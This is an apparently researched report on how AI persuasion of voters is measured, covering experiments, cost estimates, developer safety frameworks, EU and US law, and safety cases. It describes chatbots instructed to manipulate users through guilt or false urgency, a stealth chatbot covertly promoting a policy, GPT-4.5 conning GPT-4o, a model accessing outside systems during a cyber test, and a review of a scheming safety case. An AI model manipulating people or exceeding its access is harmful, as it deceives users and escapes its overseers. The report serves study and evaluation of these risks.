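The researchers also tested whether people who heard more arguments were more persuaded. They used software to predict how often the stealth chatbot would have raised UBI in conversations from before the experiment. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. Yet for each standard deviation increase in predicted openings, the stealth effect changed by −0.003 SD, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038.

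Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that rarity alone can't explain the small effect. The complier calculation supports that conclusion better than this test does. The average participant had 1.21 conversations and moved by 0.034 SD. If persuasion grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the top third would move by about 0.053 SD and the bottom third by 0.022, a gap of 0.031 SD that is too small for an experiment of this size to detect. The result is evidence against a steep rise in persuasion with each additional argument, but a proportional rise would probably have produced the same result.

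When forecasting the effect of a more aggressive chatbot, we can't safely assume that ten times as many mentions would have ten times the effect, but the experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect.

### What each method estimates

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "effect" to mean different quantities. The table shows what each method estimates and how it is likely to go wrong when used to judge how much AI changes people's opinions in ordinary life.

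| Method | What it estimates | Likely error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people whether AI influenced them | Their own judgement of the effect | Too high or too low | People often report their overall opinion, or don't notice the influence |
| Polls about exposure | The share who believe they met AI-generated content | Too high or too low | People miss realistic fakes and suspect genuine material |
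| Chatbot logs | How often a subject comes up with one company's users | Too high or too low | Software misclassifies rare conversations, and a few users may account for many of them |
| Survey experiment | The average effect on participants soon after guaranteed exposure | Usually too high | Participants pay attention, and the effect has had no time to fade |
| Field experiment, by assignment | The average effect of deploying one system as tested | Too high or too low | Payment increases use, but a determined company could argue harder |
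| Field experiment, complier effect | The effect on people reached because of assignment | Imprecise, in either direction | Dividing by the exposure rate also magnifies chance errors |
| Comparing users with non-users | The difference between two self-selected groups | Unknown | The groups may have disagreed before anyone used AI |

Survey experiments usually seem to overstate how much AI will persuade people in ordinary use. They can also understate how persuasive AI could be, because a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot doesn't build up trust. Their estimates may be accurate for a campaign that pays people to talk with a chatbot.

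The results are better combined by using each method for the step it measures well and multiplying the estimates. Averaging them makes no sense because the methods estimate different quantities. An average of 0.36 and 0.034 SD would describe neither an overt conversation nor eight weeks with a stealth chatbot.

An exposure rate and an effect size can be multiplied only if they describe the same kind of contact. In the UBI experiment, 51% of people were expected to receive an argument. Combining that with the 0.36 SD effect of an overt conversation would predict an average effect of 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD. The actual estimate was 0.034 SD, and even the top of its interval was 0.069. The prediction was too high because the exposure rate was for brief asides, while the effect size was for a full conversation.

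### Receiving a message and accepting it

In their framework of reception and acceptance, Chen and colleagues similarly multiply the number of people reached by the effect on each to get the number persuaded. Dividing the cost of reaching one person by the effect on that person gives a cost per persuaded voter. Here a "persuaded voter" means one additional supporter of the tuition policy about a month later, not an additional vote for a candidate.

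For the acceptance step, the researchers used their own survey experiment, in which both the chatbot and the human video raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points at the follow-up. But people watching a television or YouTube advertisement pay less attention than paid participants, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. They used the lowest figure, which reduces the video's effect to 0.05 points, but did not discount the chatbot's 5 points.

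For the receiving step, the researchers collected prices. Political practitioners said that YouTube ads viewers can't skip cost about $50 per thousand views in the 2024 election. To find the cost of a chatbot conversation, the researchers ran small ad campaigns on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They also priced conversations on Prolific.

| How the campaign reaches a voter | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
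|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an invitation on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper than advertisements, but this depends almost entirely on how much of each one's measured effect is assumed to carry over outside the study. If advertisements kept 14% of their survey effect, as the median expert estimated, they would persuade 0.7% of the people who saw them, and the cost per persuaded voter would fall to about $7. Even if the chatbot kept all of its effect outside the study, the cheapest chatbot route would cost less per persuaded voter than advertisements only if advertisements kept less than about 2% of theirs.

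A smaller discount is probably right for the chatbot, because someone typing replies is paying attention, but applying no discount at all is hard to defend. When the researchers read the transcripts, people recruited through Meta seemed less willing to engage than people from Prolific. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* adds that scepticism about AI may be greater outside a scientific study. Chen and colleagues chose assumptions that favour the chatbot and acknowledge that they could be overstating its effect, so $48 to $74 should be read as a lower limit on the cost, not a forecast.

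Newer models change the result less than one might expect. In the later experiment, the chatbots' immediate effect on support for the tuition policy was about 20 points. If the same proportion of that effect lasted, the cheapest method would cost about $31 per persuaded voter. Advertisements would still cost less if they kept more than about 3% of their effect.

Apart from price, chatbot persuasion is limited by how few people can be recruited to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. Showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and persuade 57,000 voters, a shift of 0.04 percentage points among the people reached. Recruiting Prolific's roughly 110,000 American users would persuade 5,500. By the same method, one month of YouTube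 advertisements would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000, and a campaign could run them month after month.

At the prices in the test, the 130-million-person campaign would cost about $4 million. That is cheap for a national campaign, which suggests that getting people's attention would be harder than funding the campaign. The price would probably rise once the campaign had reached the people most willing to chat.

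### A population calculation

The same logic can turn an experimental result into a shift in public opinion. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose 5% of voters have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, support for a proposal rises by 10 percentage points among them, and half of that rise lasts until the vote. The net shift across all voters is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 percentage points, or 2,500 people in a million. In a yes-or-no vote, this changes the margin by 0.5 points, because each person who switches adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other.

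Doubling any one of the three inputs doubles the answer, but researchers know more about some inputs than others. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input, with its starting value | Low value | Net shift | High value | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who have a persuasive conversation (5%) | 0.9% | 0.045 points | 40% | 2 points |
| Immediate effect on them (10 points) | 1 point | 0.025 points | 21 points | 0.53 points |
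| Share of the effect that lasts (50%) | 14% | 0.07 points | 60% | 0.3 points |

The low value for reach is the response to the Meta advertisement. The high value is the share of US adults who said in one survey that they had used AI for election-related information, which is an extreme upper limit because most of those exchanges were probably not persuasive. The immediate effect ranges from about the size Coppock and colleagues found for presidential advertisements to the size found for the overt conversation about UBI. The figures for persistence come from follow-up surveys three weeks to ten months after a conversation.

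Reach adds the most uncertainty, since its high value is 44 times its low one. The immediate effect varies by a factor of 21 and persistence by a factor of about 4. With all three inputs low, the net shift is about 0.001 points, or roughly one voter in 80,000. With all three high, it is 5 points. Another survey experiment would leave most of this uncertainty even if it measured the immediate effect exactly.

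Multiplying averages also assumes that the people a chatbot reaches are as persuadable as the participants in the experiment. Velez and colleagues think they are probably less persuadable in politics, because the people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be the most engaged, and their views are the hardest to change. If the 5% moved by 4 points instead of 10, the net shift would be 0.1 points.

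The calculation also leaves out the effects of rival campaigns and of any advertising that the conversations replace. If a rival's chatbot reaches as many people with equal success, the net shift is zero.

### The dispute over reach

Simon and Altay argue that limited reach and attention are a good reason to expect AI in general to have small effects. AI makes political content cheaper to produce, but voters already have far more of it than they can read. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta ads alone during the 2024 US presidential race, yet careful tests find that advertising persuades few people. Commercial advertising is not much more effective. In a meta-analysis Simon and Altay cite, raising the advertising budget by 1% increased sales by an average of about 0.12% in the short term.

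They also point out that party loyalty, social groups and economic circumstances already shape how people vote, and that new information tends to move them only slightly. Correcting a false claim, for example, reliably makes people's beliefs more accurate but hardly changes how they feel about the politician who made it. On this view, better arguments from AI are limited by the same factors as earlier arguments from people.

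This case is strong for AI-written posts, advertisements and fake videos, which compete for attention like any other content, but weaker for chatbots, because users come to them with questions and read the answers. Simon and Altay rely partly on the 2024 elections, in which the predicted upheaval didn't happen, but election results are weaker evidence than the advertising experiments.

Others reply that past reach is a poor guide to the future. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, predicts that voice and chat agents will become a routine part of campaigns as they get cheaper, including for candidates who couldn't previously afford large staffs. Chen and colleagues worry about people who treat AI systems as authoritative sources on politics, since anyone who gained control of such a system could influence them without paying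 for their attention.

The evidence so far supports only part of this reply. Use is growing, and about a tenth of US conversations with Claude touched on politics on Election Day in 2026. But over the eight weeks of the UBI experiment, which ended about a month before the vote, only 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the midterms. The experiment also tested the route that worries Chen and colleagues, control over a chatbot people already use, and found that a discreet version persuaded very few people. It does not show what would happen if users asked such a chatbot directly how to vote. In that case, reach and attention would no longer limit persuasion, and the large effects from survey experiments might be a better guide.

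Another reply is that tiny shifts can decide close elections. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million, and a shift of 0.25 points would have been far more than enough to reverse the result. This shows that a small effect can have large consequences, but the same is true of advertisements, canvassing and bad weather, so it doesn't show that AI has a larger effect than other things that sway voters. The argument is stronger when applied to the owner of a popular chatbot, because a company could tilt its answers everywhere at once and benefit wherever the margin turned out to be small, while a campaign has to guess which races will be close.

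Simon and Altay and their critics recognize that AI could do harm without changing anyone's vote, for example by eroding trust. Most experiments would fail to detect this kind of harm. Suppose fake videos become so common that everyone's trust in genuine footage falls by 5 points on a 100-point scale, including people who have never seen a fake. An experiment that shows a fake video to half its participants would find no difference in trust between the groups, because both would already have lost the 5 points.

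The same problem arises if people pass on what a chatbot told them. When participants repeat its arguments to friends in the control group, both groups' views shift and the measured effect shrinks. When friends argue back, as Hovland expected, the effect on each user really does shrink, so the smaller estimate is correct. Researchers can detect such spillovers by comparing whole towns or social networks instead of individuals, but none of the AI experiments described here did so. The cause of a loss of trust would also be hard to identify, because Simon and Altay suspect that alarming predictions about AI also reduce people's confidence in elections.

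## What evidence do developers and governments rely on now?

AI developers must decide whether a model is safe to release, and governments must decide what to ban, before researchers know how much AI persuades people outside experiments. Some developers run survey experiments or cheaper tests that imitate them, and others mostly watch for misuse after release. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI depends partly on whether a technique changed someone's decision, while American states mostly regulate the content itself.

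### OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model's abilities are dangerous. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion after testing its effect on political opinions. The model's articles and chats were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. For a later model, o1, OpenAI asked people to rate replies to posts from r/changemyview. They judged the model's reply more persuasive than a human one about 80–90% of the time. These ratings measure how persuasive a reply seems, which is a weak guide to whether it changes minds.

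The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A gradual shift in opinion before an election would be unlikely to meet these criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor for violations.

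OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories of harm it tracks, arguing that it needs solutions at a "systemic or societal level". The newsletter writer thezvi called this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The dispute is about which harms are severe enough to track. OpenAI did not base the change on a finding that its models persuade few people, so the change is not evidence that they are safe in this respect.

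OpenAI (2026) returned to the subject on 28 May, when it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, and sets three tiers of severity for every risk except manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cyber test.

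Monitoring can show who is trying to misuse a model and sometimes how far their posts spread. Bengio and colleagues cite investigations by AI companies that found little sign that people widely shared content from influence operations. This is useful evidence about exposure, but the companies can't see whether the posts changed readers' minds. Monitoring customers also doesn't cover a company's own conduct, such as changing its chatbot's instructions, which was the subject of the stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues.

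### Google's threshold

Google tests its models for manipulation before releasing them. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this is reasonably likely to cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google would require a safety case before releasing a model that reached this level.

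The wording sets a stricter test than most research on persuasion, because it requires a change in behaviour as well as belief. But it doesn't quantify "substantially", and Google calls the threshold exploratory. In version 3.1, from April 2026, the latest version listed by Google DeepMind, Google recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches the threshold, partly because it expects manipulation to do harm slowly enough for society to respond.

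Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applies the threshold. Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured both groups' opinions before and after, and whether they were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

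Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the flashcards on most measures. Google found no significant difference between the two models and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the threshold. But the comparison between models was weak. If Google divided the 421 people evenly between the models, and about half of each group changed their answer, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 14 percentage points and would probably have missed a smaller one. Small improvements could add up over several generations of models, though the comparison with flashcards should eventually show this.

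Google reports its results as *odds ratios*, which are hard to translate into estimates of harm. Suppose 20% of people change sides after reading the cards and 30% after talking with the chatbot. The odds are 20 to 80 and 30 to 70, or 0.25 and 0.43, so the ratio is 1.7. A rise from 2% to 3.4% gives the same ratio. To judge the danger, a reader needs to know how many people would have changed sides anyway and what happened as a result of the changes.

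### What the larger studies add

Akbulut and colleagues expanded the Gemini test with nine experiments on policy, finance and health. Outcomes varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. This is a problem for the 2025 decision on Gemini 3 Pro, because Google released the model in many countries after testing its effects on people in only one.

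The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, such as appeals to guilt or a false sense of urgency. These appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was told only to promote one side, but the policy results for the two versions did not differ significantly. In the other subjects, the manipulative version did better on only two measures, one in finance and one in health.

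People were less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged another group. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the model may have tried fear on people who were already resisting. They also tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests. Even so, counting tactics is evidently a poor way to predict how many people a model will persuade. It may still be worth doing, because a developer can reasonably object to a chatbot that tries to frighten people, whether or not it persuades them.

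*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a post announcing the studies, describes the method as a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world". A note in the same post cautions that participants' behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict their behaviour outside it. The note is the more accurate description, because researchers have validated parts of the method but nobody has shown that a model's score predicts its effect on ordinary users.

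### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's and Google's frameworks. The company said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should behave, forbids manipulation and tells Claude to treat any influence it would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The ban does not depend on evidence about effects, so it would prohibit what the stealth chatbot did even though that chatbot persuaded almost nobody. Anthropic would still need separate evidence that Claude follows it.

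xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups harmful manipulation with weapons and cybersecurity among the capabilities that the company assesses. Developers therefore disagree even about what kind of problem this is: a dangerous capability to test for, a form of misuse to monitor or a matter of how the model should behave.

### Using models in place of people

Studies with hundreds of participants are slow and expensive, and developers may want to test a new version of a model every few days. Many developers therefore use another model in place of people, either to judge text or to play the person being persuaded.

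Models can identify what a text contains reasonably well. Akbulut and colleagues used one to find manipulative tactics and checked it against 5,401 human annotations. They had validated it only on policy conversations, so they did not use it for finance or health. Human readers can check whether a reply appeals to guilt, but whether it would change someone's mind depends on that person.

Models have done worse at that second question. In its 2024 study *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, Anthropic recorded people's opinions before and after they read arguments, and also had a model score the arguments. The model's scores did not correlate well with the human results. Anthropic suggested that models might favour their own writing. This was an early test, and newer models may score arguments more accurately, but a developer would need new data from people to show that.

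In other tests, one model tries to manipulate another. OpenAI used two such games to test GPT-4.5 in early 2025. In one, GPT-4.5 posed as a con artist and got money from GPT-4o in more than half of the conversations. In the other, it tried to trick its partner into saying a secret word. These games are good for comparing how well models pursue a hidden goal over several turns. But GPT-4o, unlike a person, had nothing to lose by handing over the money.

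Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, compared how simulated and real people respond to persuasion. They tried to persuade about 1,200 American adults to act in more environmentally friendly ways, such as using less plastic. Some participants read a fixed text and others chatted with an AI for up to five rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,200 AI personas based on those participants and another 1,200 invented personas. The views of both kinds of persona shifted significantly, while the real participants' views barely changed. Personas based on real participants came closer to the human results but still exaggerated the effects.

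Simulated personas that doubled every effect could still rank models correctly. But if real people hardly respond, there may be little difference between the models, and the personas may be picking up differences that don't exist. Doudkin and colleagues covered only one topic, with models that are now old. Personas could also understate effects, because a model trained to resist manipulation might be harder to fool than a tired person.

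Simulating users can also change how the persuading model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than in those with real people, probably because simulated users talk differently. The Google report also used simulated users, but relied mainly on the human study to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached the threshold.

The most successful substitute for testing on people in this area learned from human results. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model to choose a small chatbot's replies, and this made the chatbot more persuasive to new people, so persuasion can be predicted to some degree. However, the model learned what changes stated attitudes in paid studies, so it would share any bias in those studies.

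### What the European ban requires

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of the most capable models meet their obligations under its AI Act. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, whether or not anyone has observed the harm. It describes this risk as strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. Signatories are supposed to evaluate their models and define measurable risk tiers. OpenAI's governance framework therefore includes a heading for manipulation tiers, but no tiers are listed under it.

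Article 5 of the AI Act goes further. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems whose subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this leads people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The effect doesn't have to be intended.

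The third condition requires a comparison between potential outcomes. A regulator would have to consider what the person would have decided without the technique, which nobody can observe. An experiment can still put a lower limit on how many decisions the technique changed. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of customers chose a sponsored book when the chatbot promoted those books, compared with 26.8% when it only listed them first. Leaving chance aside, the promotion changed the decisions of at least 34.4% of customers, or 56% of those who chose a sponsored book.

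That would be strong evidence of changed decisions, but choosing the wrong novel is not significant harm. The stealth chatbot dealt with a serious matter, a vote on national policy, but shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point. If support rose from 50% to 51%, the experiment would show only that the chatbot had changed at least 1 in 51 of the supporting votes, or about 2%. Experiments that measure only attitudes can't directly show that the condition is met, because the ban concerns decisions.

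Harm is the hardest condition to study. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm, so they measured small losses, such as a badly invested bonus, as a proxy for larger ones. The words "reasonably likely" allow a regulator to act before anyone is hurt, but someone still has to argue that small losses in a study predict the loss of savings outside it. They may not, because people may be much more careful with their savings than with a study bonus.

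### State laws on election deepfakes

At least 28 American states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Texas passed the first in 2019, making it a crime to create and distribute a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. Other states require a label. Whether content breaks these laws generally depends on what it shows, when it appears and what its maker intended, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that any voter believed it.

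Lawmakers have usually relied on striking incidents. In January 2024, for example, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote in the presidential primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind it $6 million for faking the caller ID. No one knows how many people skipped the primary because of the call. A state may not need to know this to prohibit impersonation, since lying to voters about an election is wrong even if the lie fails.

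Evidence about persuasive effects can matter in court. American judges generally allow restrictions on political speech only if the restrictions serve a compelling interest and go no further than necessary. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California deepfake laws, one on free-speech grounds. A state defending such a law has to explain why a milder remedy, such as letting the candidate reply, would not be enough.

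Lawmakers who require labels also assume that labels work. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which warning labels raised the share of people who correctly identified AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so almost four in five people still missed the fakes. Bengio and colleagues also find that labelling has not proven effective at reducing manipulation. Labels may still be worth having because voters have an interest in knowing where a video came from, but that is a different justification from preventing persuasion.

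### How the International AI Safety Report judges the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisers were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives governments a shared summary of this research. Bengio and colleagues do not formally grade the evidence, but their wording shows much more confidence about effects in experiments than about effects in ordinary life. They find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in ordinary life, or that it is more effective there than what people produce without AI. They also report that there is limited understanding of why AI persuades and that the evidence for every proposed remedy is mixed.

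According to the report, most studies use self-reported agreement, but a government may care more about votes, purchases or violence. The report's table of seven representative experiments has other gaps. Four of the experiments have no human comparison, so they can't show that AI is worse than existing propaganda. The table mentions a lasting effect for only one experiment, in which AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that is also the only one the report marks as arguably beneficial.

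The report avoids recommending policies and warns that tests may overestimate or underestimate persuasion. A minister could accurately quote it to support either caution or restraint. This reflects the evidence fairly, but it leaves room for simpler claims, which often come from surveys.

### From a poll to a "democratic emergency"

In the Demos poll of May 2026, 30% of respondents said they remembered seeing political deepfakes. Later claims about the result were stronger. Azzurra Moores of Demos told *The Independent* that deepfakes were "already flooding people's social media feeds", and that widespread exposure and low confidence in spotting fakes were "setting the stage for a democratic emergency". In the article's opening sentence, Cooke wrote that Demos had warned the UK was already facing one.

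Politicians then drew on the result. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, called reports of "growing numbers" of deepfakes deeply alarming, though a single poll can't show growth. Demos urged ministers to add protections to the Representation of the People Bill, which was already before Parliament. The government had not adopted Demos's earlier proposal for clearer legal duties for platforms and AI developers.

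Two other findings from the poll are more relevant to harm. Among people who remembered a deepfake, 56% said it showed its subject negatively, and 16% of all respondents said they had seen deepfakes more than five times. Neither figure shows that anyone thought worse of a politician afterwards. The poll did not test whether people recognised the fakes correctly, whether the fakes changed opinions, or whether these changes threatened the election or trust in it, so concluding from the poll that there was an emergency requires assuming all three.

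In the survey, 43% of respondents said they were not confident that they could identify a deepfake, compared with 38% who were. People are the best authority on their own confidence, so the survey supports a claim about public unease, but not one about influence.

### Ranking risks by opinion

The World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, asks experts each year to rate how severe global risks will be. In 2024 and 2025, they ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk for the next two years. In the 2026 report, they ranked it second, after economic conflict between countries.

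The organisation's Global Risks Perception Survey measures people's perceptions of risks. More than a thousand people from business, government, universities and other fields rate each risk on a scale from 1 to 7. Most have not studied persuasion, and their answers may reflect widely read news stories. The misinformation category covers all kinds of false information, whether or not AI was involved. A change in rank is also hard to interpret. Misinformation could fall to second place only because another risk had come to seem worse.

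The ranking entered politics quickly. In her speech at Davos in January 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described misinformation as the business community's "top concern" and presented the EU's rules for online platforms as part of the answer. She was careful to call it a concern. Others cite the ranking as showing that misinformation *is* the world's greatest short-term risk, but it measures only how worried people are.

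People who work in politics have proved barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade, so there is little reason to expect a mixed panel of executives and officials to judge the effect of AI-generated content more accurately. Expert opinion still has some value as a forecast. Specialists can notice dangers before anyone has data on them, and when a risk is new, informed judgement may be the only evidence available.

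### The case for using surveys anyway

Surveys are fast, which matters because developers may release a new generation of AI before researchers have finished measuring the last one. Opinium interviewed 2,005 people for Demos in a week, while the stealth persuasion experiment took about three months and nearly five million invitations.

Governments can also legitimately respond to public concern. An election has to be fair, and the losing side has to accept the result. If many voters believe they can't tell real footage from fake, a government might reasonably fund a verification service or ask broadcasters to explain how they check videos. Either step would respond to a loss of confidence, which the poll did measure.

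The strongest argument for acting on limited evidence is that governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. But those that act early may entrench measures that don't work, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." How serious this dilemma is depends on the measure. A public information campaign costs little and is easy to stop, while a criminal law on political speech is harder to reverse and can punish satire, so it needs better support than a survey of what people remember.

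Timing made the choice harder in Britain. The bill was before Parliament in June 2026, and results from the Electoral Commission's detection pilot were at least six months away. Ministers who waited for the results might have missed the chance to amend the bill. The pilot would also have measured only how common deepfakes were, not whether they had changed any votes.

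## Which study designs could support claims about persuasion risk?

The Demos poll could show how many people remember seeing a political deepfake, but not whether deepfakes threatened an election. Other evidence is also misleading when people use it for claims it can't test. For each of seven common claims, the table lists the least demanding design that could support it and a popular design that can't.

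| Claim | Weakest design that suffices | Common design that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The public is worried | A neutrally worded survey of a representative sample | A ranking of risks by invited experts |
| People are meeting this content | Platform or browsing records, sorted by a method with known error rates | A poll asking whether people have seen a deepfake |
| This model can persuade | A randomized survey experiment with a control group | Ratings of how persuasive its messages seem |
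| It persuades more than people or earlier models do | Random assignment to either persuader within one experiment | A comparison of effects from separate studies |
| It changes what people do | A randomized experiment that records the act | A randomized experiment that records attitudes or intentions |
| Deploying it shifts opinion across a population | Random variation in a system people already use, counting everyone assigned | The effect in a survey experiment multiplied by the number of users |
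| A safeguard reduces the effect | Random assignment to persuasion with or without the safeguard | A test of whether people notice a label |

A survey is enough to show that the public is worried, because people know whether they are worried. Showing that people are exposed to AI-generated content requires records of what appeared on their screens, because people often can't recognise it.

One well-run experiment can show that a model can persuade people, even if the participants were paid and attentive, because the claim is only that the model persuades under some conditions. Showing that a model can't persuade is much harder, because a different prompt or audience might have given a different result.

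To show that one persuader beats another, a study has to test both in the same way. Chen and colleagues raise doubts about Anthropic's 2024 comparison of arguments written by models and by people. Repeat participants were much more common among those who read the human arguments, and the analysis compared the two kinds of argument across different topics instead of within each topic. Either could have biased the result. The size of an AI's advantage also depends on how persuasive the material it is compared with is. In the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the information cards took the form of focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the AI's advantage was smaller on health than on finance or policy.

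A study that supports a claim about behaviour has to record the act itself or something close to it, because the conversations that change attitudes most don't reliably produce the most action. A study that supports a claim about a population also has to include the many users who never discuss politics. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to this standard, though the researchers paid participants and built the platform themselves.

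### Building a safety case

Developers can combine several of these claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which it holds. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. A developer therefore could not justify releasing a chatbot just by pointing to a lack of evidence that it sways voters.

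A safety case starts with a top claim. For a chatbot, it might be that "over the next six months, offering this chatbot in this country will not shift public opinion on any ballot question by more than half a percentage point, compared with not offering it". This wording fixes the period, place, outcome, size and comparison, so that a reviewer can tell what would make the claim false. Sub-claims then support it:

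| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: one conversation shifts opinion by at most a stated amount | Randomized experiments with a model trained and instructed to persuade | Better prompts, longer use or effects on action that the tests missed |
| Reach: at most a stated share of voters will have such a conversation | Logs that count people over a whole campaign | A surge of political questions before an election |
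| Safeguards: refusals, filters and bans stop at least a stated share of these conversations | Attempts by hired testers to get around them | A new way around them, or a copy of the model that the company doesn't control |
| Detection: someone will notice a persuasion campaign and stop it within a stated time | Trials in which one team hides a persuasive instruction and another looks for it | Instructions that affect only certain users |

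Suppose the developer shows that a conversation shifts opinion by at most 25 percentage points, that at most 4% of voters would have one and that safeguards stop at least half of these conversations. The shift across all voters is then at most 25 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.5 points, which just meets the top claim. If up to 6% of voters would have a conversation, the limit would be 0.75 points and the case would fail. The safeguard figure has to come from testers who try hard to get around the safeguards, because someone who finds a way to do so can use it thousands of times.

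*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out the safeguards part in detail for a hypothetical developer. Testers try to get the model to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each tester gets answered as they spend more time trying. The developer uses these results to estimate how much effort misuse would take and how many people would make that effort, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model. A persuasion case needs the same subtraction, since campaigns can already hire writers and buy advertisements.

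In this example, testing continues after release, and the developer promises to fix any problem within a month of noticing that risk is rising towards the limit. It therefore has to show that risk will stay below the limit for at least the next month. A month would be too long for elections, because a campaign that began three weeks before the vote would be over before the developer responded.

Refusals, filters and account bans restrain users but not the chatbot's owner. A persuasion case would have to address the owner separately, by recording every change to the chatbot's instructions, limiting who can make changes and letting outsiders check the chatbot's answers.

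### What outside reviewers found in a real case

In a safety case for a different risk, Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasons that the model would need both expert-level stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests suggest it lacks at least one. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praised the clarity of the argument but found several problems that a persuasion safety case could easily share.

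One problem was the claim that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. A persuasion case would have a similar flaw if it assumed that a chatbot can affect an election only by changing people's minds, because the chatbot might instead get one side's existing supporters to vote.

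The tests were also weaker evidence than they appeared. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that the reviewers found that the tests only weakly supported the stronger claims about what the model couldn't do. The reviewers used confirmation theory, which measures how much more likely a result is if a claim is true than if it is false.

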